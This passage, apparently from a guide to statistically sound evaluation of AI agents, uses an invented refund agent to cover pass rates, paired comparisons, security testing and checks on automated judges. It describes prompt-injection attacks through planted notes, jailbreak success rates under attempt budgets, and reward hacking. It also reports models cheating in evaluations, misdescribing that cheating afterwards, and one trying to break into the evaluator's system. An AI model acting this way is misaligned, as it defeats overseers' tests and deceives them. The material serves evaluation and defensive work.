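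NIST's more practical guidance, AI 800-2, covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the initial public draft came out on January 30, 2026, with comments due by March 31. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version since. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which builds on AI 800-2, still linked to the draft in July. It is written for third-party evaluators and does not cover how to interpret results. A release report that cites AI 800-2 should call it a draft and note that its practices are voluntary.

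### Several attempts at the same case

Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so a team may run each case several times. It can then report three different rates: the average success rate of a single attempt (*pass@1*), the share of cases with at least one success in k attempts (*pass@k*), and the share with success in all k (*pass^k*). Here are two invented suites of ten tasks, with eight attempts at each task:

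| | Every task succeeds 90% of the time | Nine tasks always succeed, one never does |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight | Almost 100% | 90% |
| Success in all eight | 43% | 90% |

The 43% is 0.9 to the eighth power. The two agents have the same average but need different repairs. The first is unreliable on every task, so nobody can tell in advance which customer will get a bad answer. The second has one broken task, which engineers can find and either fix or send to a person.

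NIST found a similar contrast in real results. Models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of reasoning questions, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments are valid. The averages don't show that results varied more from one question to the next on the table set, while repeated answers to the same question were more consistent.

The choice among the three rates depends on how people will use the system. "At least one success" suits a programmer who generates eight solutions and has tests to pick out one that works. It suits a refund agent badly, because a customer gets only one answer. It does suit attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one works. For ordinary service, "all eight" is the demanding measure, and it matters most for requests that arrive every day.

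The team has to compute these rates case by case. If a case has s successes in n attempts, the estimated chance that k attempts all succeed is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the s successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. For nine successes in ten attempts and k = 8, that is 9 ÷ 45, or 20%. The estimate for one case is noisy but right on average, and the team then averages the estimates over the suite. Raising the suite's overall rate to the eighth power instead would give 43% for both invented suites, which is far too low for the second.

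*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the consistency of 18 models on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam rising from them in a picture. The Google researchers wrote 544 prompts in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. All five reached 100% of the families when the measure allowed several tries, but averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, when it required success across repeated tries and close variants. The gap between the lenient and strict measures was 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent model and 80.1 for the least consistent.

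The size of these gaps does not generalize to ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries and the failure would look absurd to a person, which selects for questions on which models are erratic. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which matters little to a refund agent unless customers send photographs of damaged goods. With only 136 families, one model's score of 86% has a Wilson interval of about 79% to 91%. Still, they found that a model can have a 97% single-try rate and much lower consistency, which is a good reason to run the most common requests more than once. The exam has only single-turn tasks, and an agent that takes ten steps has more chances to make a mistake.

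Repeated attempts also make the ordinary pass rate more precise. In Miller's example, the chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. A second attempt at each question removes a third of the variance (the square of the standard error), and four attempts remove half. No number of attempts can remove more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. A confidence interval that treats five attempts at each of 200 cases as 1,000 independent results will be too narrow. The team should average the attempts within each case and compute the interval over the 200 averages.

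A model's temperature setting controls how much its answers vary. Miller advises against lowering it to get a steadier pass rate unless the product will run at that lower temperature. The change alters the behaviour under test and can even increase the variance between questions.

### Comparing two versions

A team usually wants to know whether the candidate is worse than the baseline. The comparison is most precise when both attempt the same cases. Both must also be scored the same way. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls for the same criteria and graders for every system in a comparison. Suppose the baseline passes 180 of the 200 cases in a harder suite and the candidate passes 174.

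| | Candidate passed | Candidate failed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline passed | 170 | 10 |
| Baseline failed | 4 | 16 |

The candidate broke ten cases and fixed four, a net drop of six cases, or 3 percentage points. If the team treats the two runs as unrelated samples, it adds their variances and gets a margin of 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10/200 + 0.87 × 0.13/200), or ±6.2 points. But 186 of the 200 cases had the same result in both versions, so they don't contribute to the difference. The *paired* calculation uses the 14 that changed and gives a margin of 1.96 × √((14/200 − 0.03²)/200), or ±3.6 points. The paired interval for the change is −6.6 to +0.6 points.

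Miller calls this gain in precision free because it needs no extra runs, only the result for each case. The gain depends on the two versions tending to fail the same cases, which is likely when one is an update of the other.

The interval includes zero, so the team has not shown that the candidate is worse. It hasn't shown that the candidate is as good either, because the results are compatible with anything from a small improvement to a 6.6-point rise in the error rate. The earlier claim of a rise below one point is therefore unresolved in Srivastava's scheme, which never treats an unresolved claim as safe.

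A one-point margin requires a very large test set. If the two versions were equal and still disagreed on 7% of cases, as here, the team would need about 5,500 cases for an 80% chance of ruling out a one-point rise. Detecting a real three-point drop with the same probability would take about 600. With 200 cases, the team can reliably detect only drops of about five points or more. Miller's example, which makes different assumptions about the scores, needs 969 questions to detect a three-point difference.

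In the original example, the old refund agent passed 196 of 200 cases and the new one passed 190. Those pass rates, 98% and 95%, don't show which cases changed, and that affects how strong the evidence of a regression is. If the new agent fails the same four cases as the old one plus six others, six cases have broken and none has improved. A split at least that lopsided would occur about 3% of the time if the two versions were equally good. If the new agent instead fixed all four old failures and broke ten other cases, the pass rates would be the same, but a split at least that lopsided would occur about 18% of the time.

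With so few changed cases, this exact calculation, which treats each changed case as a coin toss, is safer than the normal approximation. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that the non-Bayesian intervals they tried for paired comparisons contained the true difference too rarely on small suites. They recommend a Bayesian method that takes the pairing into account. *AGO AI Quality Gate* also compares versions with a Bayesian calculation but treats the runs as unpaired.

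The engineers should read all ten broken cases, whether or not the overall difference is within the margin. Some will be noise, because an agent that passes each case 90% of the time will give different results on about 18% of cases when the team runs it twice. But three failures on the same refund rule would be a useful lead.

### Cases that come from the same source

The formulas so far assume that cases are independent. Tickets that share a template or reword the same original are not, because an agent that misunderstands one will probably misunderstand the others.

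*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measures how the number of templates behind a test affects the variation in its scores, using a small mathematics model and a benchmark that generates variants of school problems. Scores on 100-problem tests typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one random draw to the next when the problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals stayed about the same width, so on the ten-template tests they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

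The standard correction is the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per source and ρ measures how similar the results from one source are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent cases. If the 200 refund cases are five rewordings each of 40 tickets, and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 3 and the suite is equivalent to about 67 independent cases. The Wilson interval for a 95% pass rate then widens from 91.0–97.3% to roughly 86.9–98.2%.

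The effect of this grouping varies a great deal with the type of source. Qiu's templates had a ρ of about 0.74. On SWE-bench Verified, where the sources are software projects, ρ was about 0.04 for a typical system. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects were worth only about 26 drawn from the whole benchmark. Miller found a similar range in real results from Anthropic's models. Allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage, but increased it by only 10% on another reading test.

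Miller's remedy is the *clustered standard error*, which uses the test results to estimate how alike results within a group are. It works well with hundreds of groups but badly with a handful. Qiu tested a related method that resamples whole groups. Its intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects, and never with one, because a single project contains no information about how projects differ. Qiu instead estimated ρ from earlier results and used it to widen the ordinary intervals. This brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% for single-attempt scores, but coverage was as low as 76% for the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts.

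Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered standard errors fail on small suites, and that a Bayesian model of the groups did well. Their simulated data came from the same kind of model that the Bayesian method assumes, so the comparison favours it. For a release team, estimating ρ from the last few releases is probably easiest. Whichever method the team uses, the report should give the number of sources next to the number of cases, as in "200 cases from 40 tickets".

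The zero-failure bound has the same weakness, and the results can't be used to correct it, because a run with no failures can't show whether failures would have clustered.

### Categories and weights

An overall pass rate depends on the mix of cases, and the team chose the mix. Here is one way the 190 passes could break down, with each category's share of real traffic:

| Category | Passed | Rate (95% Wilson interval) | Share of traffic |
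|---|---|---|---|
| Policy questions | 59 of 60 | 98.3% (91.1–99.7%) | 80% |
| Refunds within the limit | 78 of 80 | 97.5% (91.3–99.3%) | 19% |
| Over-limit or wrong-account requests | 53 of 60 | 88.3% (77.8–94.2%) | 1% |
| All cases, counted equally | 190 of 200 | 95.0% (91.0–97.3%) | |

Weighting each category by its traffic gives 98.1%, a fair estimate of how often customers would get the right result. Weighting by potential harm, with weights of, say, 10%, 30% and 60%, gives 92.1%. All three averages are correctly calculated from the same run, and a team that has not fixed its weights in advance can pick whichever looks best. *AGO AI Quality Gate* weights categories by their share of test cases unless the team supplies shares of traffic or business criticality. Its report shows which weighting was used.

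A traffic-weighted pass rate describes typical service well but barely reflects rare, dangerous requests. In the table, the agent could fail all 60 over-limit and wrong-account cases and the traffic-weighted rate would drop by less than one point. Weighting by harm means someone has to invent the weights, and good results elsewhere can still offset a serious failure. The safest course is to show each category's row and set a separate limit on failures that are unacceptable whatever the average.

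The intervals in the category rows are wide because each row has only 60 or 80 cases. A team that wants to make a claim about over-limit requests has to collect enough of those requests, however large the whole suite is. Readers may also need a breakdown that the team did not foresee. Reynolds argues that a source report must preserve enough detail for the later claims it is meant to support, because an average can make different situations look identical. Releasing the result for every case alongside the summary preserves that detail with little effort.

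### Many metrics at once

A report with 20 independent metrics has a 64% chance of showing at least one significant difference by luck, if the candidate is no different from the baseline and each metric has a 5% chance of a false alarm. These false differences are as likely to be improvements as regressions, but the improvements are more likely to end up in the summary.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of metrics, so each of the 20 must meet a 0.25% threshold. This suits claims of improvement, but a team that applies it to safety regressions will miss more real problems. A reasonable compromise is to name two or three main metrics before the run and judge the release on those. If any other metric drops unexpectedly, the team can do a second run on fresh cases. A drop that was due to chance will usually disappear.

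Choosing among candidates raises the same problem. Suppose engineers write ten versions of the agent's instructions, each with a true pass rate of 90%, and test each version on its own sample of 200 cases. The best of the ten will score about 93% on average, because picking the highest score favors versions that got lucky samples. The report should give the winner's score on cases that were not used to choose it, and mention the other nine versions.

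### A model results line

Most of this fits into a few lines. Here is an example for the harder suite, leaving the assessment and the decision to their own records:

> The December 1, 2026 snapshot of refund suite 4.0 has 200 cases, each from a separate ticket. Each system attempted each case once, all cases had equal weight, and timeouts counted as failures. The candidate passed 174 cases and failed 26, including 3 by timeout, for a pass rate of 87.0% (95% Wilson interval 81.6% to 91.0%). The baseline passed 180 of the same cases and failed 20, for a pass rate of 90.0% (85.1% to 93.4%). Neither system had missing results. The candidate failed 10 cases that the baseline passed and passed 4 that the baseline failed, a change of −3.0 percentage points (95% paired interval −6.6 to +0.6). The candidate's weakest category was over-limit or wrong-account requests, where it passed 49 of 60 cases,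 or 81.7% (70.1% to 89.4%).

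## Testing and reporting security cases

In the earlier breakdown by category, over-limit and wrong-account requests made up 1% of the refund agent's traffic. Someone trying to steal from the company would send almost nothing but these requests, so a pass rate on ordinary tickets is weak evidence of how well the agent prevents theft, however many tickets the team tests.

A *security case* is a test case in which someone tries to make the system break a rule. In a *jailbreak*, a user writes messages meant to make the model do something it would otherwise refuse to do. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker puts instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a note on a customer's account, and the agent may follow them as if they came from the company.

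Security cases are attacks that testers thought of or that worked on an older model, whereas ordinary cases are meant to resemble what customers send. If 5% of the test attacks succeed, that doesn't mean 5% of real attacks would succeed, much less that 5% of tickets would go wrong.

Attackers can also read the agent's reply and try again, and those who adapt to a system generally succeed more often than a fixed set of attacks. Srivastava breaks the expected harm from misuse into the chance that someone attempts it, the chance that the attempt gets past the controls, and the harm if it does. The chance of an attempt changes when the system or its controls change, since a refund agent known to pay out will attract more attempts. A good average is useful in customer service, but one successful theft may be enough to cause harm, and blocking 99 others doesn't recover the money.

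### Attempt budgets

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
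| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the *attempt budget*, the number of tries the attacker gets at each case. In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave results for several budgets. VentureBeat reports that a single prompt-injection attempt against the model on a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, the attack never succeeded in 200 attempts.

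At 17.8% per attempt, the formula predicts a success rate of about 86% after ten attempts, well above what the testers saw after 200. Some cases probably broke quickly while others withstood almost every attempt, so applying the formula to their average rate overstates the chance of a breach. The formula can also understate that chance if the attacker learns from each failure. The team should run the full budget of attempts and count the cases that broke, because a single-attempt rate doesn't reveal either error.

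The report also has to state what its percentage measures. Digital Applied (2026) summarises a coding test in Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 as a 0.41% success rate with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios that broke at least once in 200 attempts, the figure already accounts for the repeated attempts. If it is the share of all attempts that succeeded, an attacker with 200 attempts per scenario could succeed at least once in up to 56% of scenarios.

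### What a security result has to state

A reader needs six things to interpret an attack success rate. The examples are for the refund agent.

- **What the attacker can touch.** The attacker can write tickets and attach documents but cannot edit the agent's instructions or the refund policy.
- **The forbidden outcome.** A refund of more than $100 leaves the company's account.
- **The attempt budget.** Testers make 20 attempts at each of 50 cases, and a case counts as broken after one success.
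- **Fixed or adapted attacks.** Testers either replay a saved set or revise their attacks against this agent.
- **Safeguards on or off.** The server-side refund limit is on, and so is the filter that screens incoming documents.
- **Useful work lost.** The agent completes a stated share of legitimate refunds with the safeguards on, and another with them off.

Fixed attacks are easy to repeat on every release, but they tend to make the newer system look better than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreaks that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. The earlier models scored worse on it, as OpenAI expected. The invented company had the same problem when it drew 50 new cases from its old agent's failures. A model may also resist only the attacks it trained on. OpenAI partly addresses this by taking half the prompts from an attacker model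 whose output it kept out of training.

Safeguard settings can differ within a single document. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model without its production safeguards, but an outside prompt-injection test in the same card used a version with safeguards enabled. A product name may not identify the tested configuration either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released in two forms with different safeguards. The configured system can also include another model. When Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1, blocks a cybersecurity request, Opus 4.8 answers the customer instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A full test of Fable 5.2 on such requests would partly test Opus 4.8.

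When a model and its safeguards change together, comparing test results before and after cannot separate their effects. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an adaptive test in which attackers tried to recover a model's hidden reasoning. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. This is good evidence about the new combination, but it does not show how well the new safeguards would protect the old model or whether the new model would resist the attacks without them.

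To credit a safeguard with reducing harm, the team has to run the same tests with it on and off. Srivastava gives an invented example in which a failure leads to harm in 12 of 40 tests (30%) without the safeguard and in 1 of 80 (1.25%) with it. These rates suggest that the safeguard removes about 96% of the harm. Srivastava's more cautious calculation divides the upper bound on the harm rate with the safeguard (6.8%) by the lower bound without it (16.6%). The result is 0.41, so the tests firmly support a reduction of only about 59%.

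When people report security cases, they most often leave out the useful work lost to refusals. A refund agent that refuses every refund would pass every security case about over-limit payments. Anthropic reports that, in cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more requests that it should accept. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, and the company adjusted their refusal limits. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its tighter cybersecurity restrictions make the models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

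The number of blocked requests doesn't measure how much legitimate work a filter prevents. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic says its safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the blocks that were eliminated were probably mistakes. But the count would also fall if the new filter had started missing attacks. A release team should run a fixed set of legitimate requests through each configuration and report how many the agent completes.

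### Attempted and completed actions

When an attack works on the refund agent's model, the agent calls the refund tool for an amount it isn't allowed to pay. The company loses money only if the payment goes through. The report should count these calls and payments separately, because the calls measure how well the model resists attacks, while the payments measure how well the whole system does, including any checks between the model and the bank.

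A team that counts only completed refunds may not notice that its model follows the instructions in every planted note and that one server-side check is preventing all the losses. If someone later misconfigures that check, the losses will start at once. Counting only attempted refunds, however, can make a well-protected system look dangerous.

Telling the model to ask first is a weaker protection than a check outside it. OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace applications, on tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counted the unintended outcomes. It then gave the models a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and get the user's approval. These are the rates of unauthorized transactions:

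| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy greatly reduced unauthorized transactions by the older model, but both models still made some. A model can misread or ignore an instruction. OpenAI designed the tasks to be difficult, so 4.3% is not an estimate of how often Astra makes unauthorized purchases in ordinary use. The policy had little effect on data leaks by Astra, which occurred in 4.3% of tests without it and 4.5% with it.

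### R-BED's refund agent

Srivastava illustrates the difference between attempts and completions with an example of a refund agent, in which all the numbers are invented. Testers planted notes containing instructions in the material the agent retrieves, and 3 of 20 notes caused it to request a refund over the limit. The exact 95% interval for that rate is 3.2% to 37.9%. The claim being tested was that a retrieved note cannot override refund policy, so a single such request would have refuted it regardless of the interval.

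A second claim, from the earlier example, is that the server-side check lets through at most 10% of over-limit refunds. Testers sent 25 over-limit requests through a sandbox copy of the payment gateway, rather than waiting for the model to make a mistake, and none of the refunds completed. The zero-failure calculation gives an upper bound of 13.7%, or 11.3% if one-sided. Both are above 10%, so the claim is unresolved. Nobody had tested how quickly the company would detect a bad refund.

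If the check let through one over-limit refund request in ten, 25 trials would still produce a clean run about 7% of the time. A team could therefore truthfully report "no over-limit refunds completed" and leave readers with the unsupported impression that the check works.

The company in the example then adds an authorization service that runs on the server, outside the model's control. A reviewer from outside the build team repeats the tests. The planted notes still cause over-limit requests, but none of 60 forced refunds completes, and the upper bound falls to 6.0%.

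| Claim | First result | Status | Later result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planted note cannot override refund policy | 3 of 20 notes caused an over-limit request | Refuted | Notes still cause such requests | Refuted, but contained |
| The server rejects over-limit refunds (limit 10%) | 0 of 25 completed, bound 13.7% | Unresolved | 0 of 60 completed, bound 6.0% | Supported within bounds |
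| Only the logged-in customer receives account data (limit 10%) | None listed | None listed | 0 of 60 forced disclosures, bound 6.0% | Supported within bounds |
| No unauthorized refund ever goes through | No production-like evidence | Unresolved | Still none | Unresolved |

The model is as easy to fool as before, and the first claim is still refuted. The second claim now holds because it is about what the server does with an over-limit request, regardless of why the model sent it. The testers could therefore force the requests instead of relying on planted notes. Because such notes work 15% of the time, producing 60 over-limit requests would have taken about 400 of them.

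Combining the two results gives an upper bound on how often a planted note leads to a payment. Srivastava treats the chance of harm as the chance that the model fails multiplied by the chance that the failure gets past the controls. The upper bounds on these two chances are 37.9% and 6.0%, which multiply to about 2.3%. The calculation assumes that the requests caused by notes resemble the forced ones.

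If the true rate were as high as the 2.3% bound, a persistent attacker who planted 100 notes would get at least one payment about 90% of the time. The true rate may well be zero, but 60 trials cannot show it. To rule out more than a 10% chance of a payment in 100 forced attempts, the testers would need 2,844 clean trials with a one-sided bound. This is one reason the 10% limit suits only a supervised pilot.

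Repeating the same trial thousands of times would add little, because a check that compares an amount with a limit usually gives the same answer every time. The testers would learn more by varying the amounts, the accounts and the routes to the payment service, and by having someone read the code.

The example has two gaps. Monitoring triggered an intervention within the agreed time in all ten drills, giving a lower bound of 69.2% on the success rate, but nobody had set a threshold for that measure. By Srivastava's own rule, the drills can't show that detection is good enough. The reviewer also reran legitimate requests after adding the new control, but the example omits how many succeeded, so the new service might have blocked some valid refunds along with the forbidden ones.

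### How far to trust a safeguard

Organisations often describe a safeguard as "in place", which may mean only that somebody installed it. Srivastava proposes four cumulative levels of assurance:

| Level | What someone has shown | For the refund limit |
|---|---|---|
| L0, Present | The control exists and is on record | The authorization service appears in the system description |
| L1, Designed | A review found that it works outside the model's judgment, that the model cannot route around it and that it fails safely | If the service goes down, no refund goes out |
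| L2, Observed | It met thresholds fixed in advance when testers challenged it | 0 of 60 forced refunds completed, against a limit of 10% |
| L3, Verified | An independent party verified the evidence for its effectiveness | A reviewer outside the build team checked that result |

A control stays at L1 if its test result misses the threshold, so a result of 0 of 25 would not have been enough for L2. The authorization service seems to meet the conditions for L3, though the example doesn't assign it a level. Srivastava requires at least L2, and expects L3, when the possible harm is severe or irreversible, such as showing one customer's data to another.

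The levels of independence describe the tester:

- **I0:** the team that builds or operates the system.
- **I1:** a separate team in the same reporting line.
- **I2:** an independent function in the same organisation, with its own reporting line.
- **I3:** an outside party with no commercial dependence on the outcome.

The two scales measure different things, since an outside tester can do a careless job and a team can honestly find faults in its own work. A control that only its builders have tested can reach L2 but no higher. Hiring an outside firm doesn't automatically make a result I3, because the firm may depend on the developer for future business. Srivastava's hypothesis that independent testers find failures that self-assessment misses is plausible but untested.

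Adding a second safeguard may help less than you would expect from multiplying the two failure rates. Suppose a document filter misses 10% of attacks and a server-side check misses 20%. If they fail independently, both miss 2% of attacks. If they share code or a supplier, they may fail on the same attacks, and both could miss as many as 10%. Without evidence of independence, the report should use 10% as the combined failure rate.

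### Published results in 2026

AI companies now publish a good deal of data on prompt injection. The figures below are attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Test | What the rate counts | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated attacker, malicious instructions in third-party content | Each query to the model | GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77%, GPT-6 Astra 0.21% | OpenAI |
| 1,810 selected attacks from Gray Swan, an AI security firm | At least one success in 15 attempts per scenario | GPT-5.6 Sol 27.0%, GPT-6 Astra 8.5% | OpenAI |
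| Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, no safeguards | At least one success by the stated attempt | 17.8% at 1, 78.6% by 200 | VentureBeat |

The first two rows come from the same system card, and Astra's figure in the second is about 40 times its figure in the first. The two tests differ in most of their design, including the attacks and the number of tries, so the ratio means little in itself. But a buyer who read only the first row would have a much more favorable view of Astra than one who read only the second.

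Test results also depend on the attacker. OpenAI tests with an automated attacker, a model called GPT-Red. It also used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, and says the model became highly resistant to them as a result. Astra's training continued that approach. A low failure rate against GPT-Red therefore partly measures how well the training worked, much like a score on practice questions. Even after this training, the failure rate varied with the route of the attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks through chat, compared with 3.77% for instructions in outside content.

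Gray Swan's attacks are a better guide to what an outsider could do. They come from its public arena, cover coding, computer use and other tools, and aim for forbidden outcomes such as data theft and unauthorized payments. The results stop at 15 attempts, and readers cannot safely extrapolate beyond that. An 8.5% attack success rate after 15 independent attempts would rise to about 45% after 100 if every scenario were equally vulnerable, but would stay at 8.5% if attacks always succeeded in a few scenarios and never in the rest.

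A model's rank can also change from one benchmark to the next. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result to date on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. On Anthropic's coding and computer-use safety tests, it scored between two earlier Anthropic models. The company with the refund agent should give more weight to whichever test better matches its own tools and attackers, and will usually have to write some of the cases itself.

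Government institutes also test models, though often for a different purpose. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated corporate network and measured whether GPT-6.2 Astra could break into it. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, averaging 15 hours and about $168 per attempt. The institute switched off the model's safeguards against cyberattacks, and the network had no cloud services, real users or security staff watching for intruders. The test measures how well the model attacks, so a high score doesn't show that an agent built on it would resist a planted note. The results do suggest that a capable attacker can now afford many attempts.

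Another study from the institute bears more directly on whether a model follows its rules. In tests published on September 28, GPT-6 Astra strayed from safety rules more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, according to Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*. OpenAI's card of September 3 had reported that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both findings may be right, since they come from different tests. OpenAI's simulation used the kind of work its own engineers do, so it is more relevant to OpenAI's internal use than to a company whose agent handles refunds.

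## Human review and the checking of automated judges

Every pass rate depends on someone or something deciding whether each run passed, and errors in those decisions make the rate wrong. A program can check whether a refund exceeded $100. Teams usually leave harder questions, such as whether the agent explained a refusal clearly, to an automated judge that can score hundreds of transcripts in minutes.

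People are needed to label reference cases and check the judge's scores against those labels. They are also needed to read full transcripts, including the tool calls, for problems that no scoring rule covers, and to settle disagreements between the judge and a person or between two people.

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe an automated gate that failed without such checks. Their company, Lumivate, runs an agent that takes food and drink orders. The gate flagged nothing in 100 generated conversations with the agent, while a person reading the same conversations confirmed 23 defects. Typical defects were items that wrongly appeared in the cart and orders that the agent failed to place after the customer confirmed them.

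The judge had flagged many such problems, with notes about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalization, so it filed 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmation or cart contents under brand voice. None of these scores affected the gate, which responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. The test conversations overrepresented difficult cases and a single analyst confirmed the 23 defects, so the miss rate may not hold elsewhere. Any team can test its own gate for this fault by giving it a transcript with a known serious defect and checking whether it blocks the release.

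### Which transcripts to read

Suppose the invented company runs its 200 refund cases five times each, and the judge passes 940 of the 1,000 transcripts. Two reviewers have time to read 300. Here is a reasonable plan, with invented findings:

| Group | Transcripts | Read | Real failures found | Estimated failures in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge failed it | 60 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Judge passed it, score near the threshold | 40 | 40 | 8 | 8 |
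| Other passes on over-limit or wrong-account requests | 100 | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| All other passes | 800 | 100, at random | 3 | 24 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 65 | 86 |

The reviewers read every failure to find its cause and to catch false alarms. Ten of the failures here are false alarms. Judges are most likely to be wrong near the threshold, and a wrong pass does the most harm on the over-limit and wrong-account requests. Reading randomly chosen passes can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for.

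Each randomly sampled pass represents eight transcripts, so the three failures found in that sample count as 24. The estimated pass rate is 91.4%, compared with the judge's 94.0%. The judge caught 50 of about 86 real failures, or 58%. Without the random sample, the team would have counted 62 failures and concluded that the judge caught 81% of them. Dividing the 65 failures found by the 300 transcripts read would overstate the failure rate, because the reviewers deliberately included the most suspicious transcripts.

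Three failures in 100 is a rough measurement. Its Wilson interval runs from 1.0% to 8.5%, which means 8 to 68 failures among the 800 transcripts and an overall pass rate between 87% and 93%. Repeated attempts at the same case widen the interval.

The team should draw the random sample by computer, with a recorded seed, before anyone starts reading. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) did this for the judges of a brain-imaging research agent. Its 20% sample contained 272 results, and the human check matched the judges' verdicts on 96% of them. The 11 disagreements were all small differences in severity. However, the check compared each result with the judge's recorded verdict, and people who see a verdict first tend to agree with it.

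### Cheating among the passes

Engineers read failures because they want to fix them. They have less reason to read passes, but successful cheating is recorded as a pass. An agent cheats, or *reward hacks*, when it gets a good score without doing the task. For example, a refund agent could write "identity verified" on a ticket without checking, and a judge given only the ticket would pass it.

In early December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker that includes cheating rates across 25 scenarios. The rates below come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The last column shows how many randomly chosen passes a reviewer would have to read for a 95% chance of seeing at least one cheat, assuming that passes contain cheating at the listed rate and the reviewer always recognises it.

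| Model | Cheating rate | Passes to read |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 373 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 72 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 4 |

The sample of 100 random passes would almost certainly expose cheating at a rate of 4.1%, but would miss it nearly half the time at 0.8%. The tracker's rates show that changing the model can greatly change how far a pass can be trusted. They don't predict how often a refund agent would cheat, since opportunities to cheat vary from task to task. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, though it developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it also ranks.

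Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it examined attempted to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests. When the institute asked about this behaviour afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it. One model, given a task that was impossible because of a setup error, ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own evaluation system. A reviewer therefore has to check the agent's actions, including its tool calls, and not just its account of them.

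A judge can help find the transcripts worth reading. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared several detectors of cheating on programming tasks with human review and found a language-model judge highly effective in unambiguous cases. NIST searched transcripts with an automated tool and had people confirm every case of successful cheating that it reported. This check removes false alarms but doesn't find cases the tool missed, so the true rate could be higher. Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would show roughly how much higher.

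### Measuring agreement

To measure a judge's accuracy, people label a sample of outputs without seeing its scores. Here are invented results for 100 outputs:

| | Human: pass | Human: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 87 | 5 |
| Judge: fail | 5 | 3 |

The judge and the human agreed on 90 of the 100 outputs, and each passed 92. But the judge caught only three of the eight failures the human found. A program that passed every output without reading it would have agreed with the human on 92 outputs, two more than the judge did.

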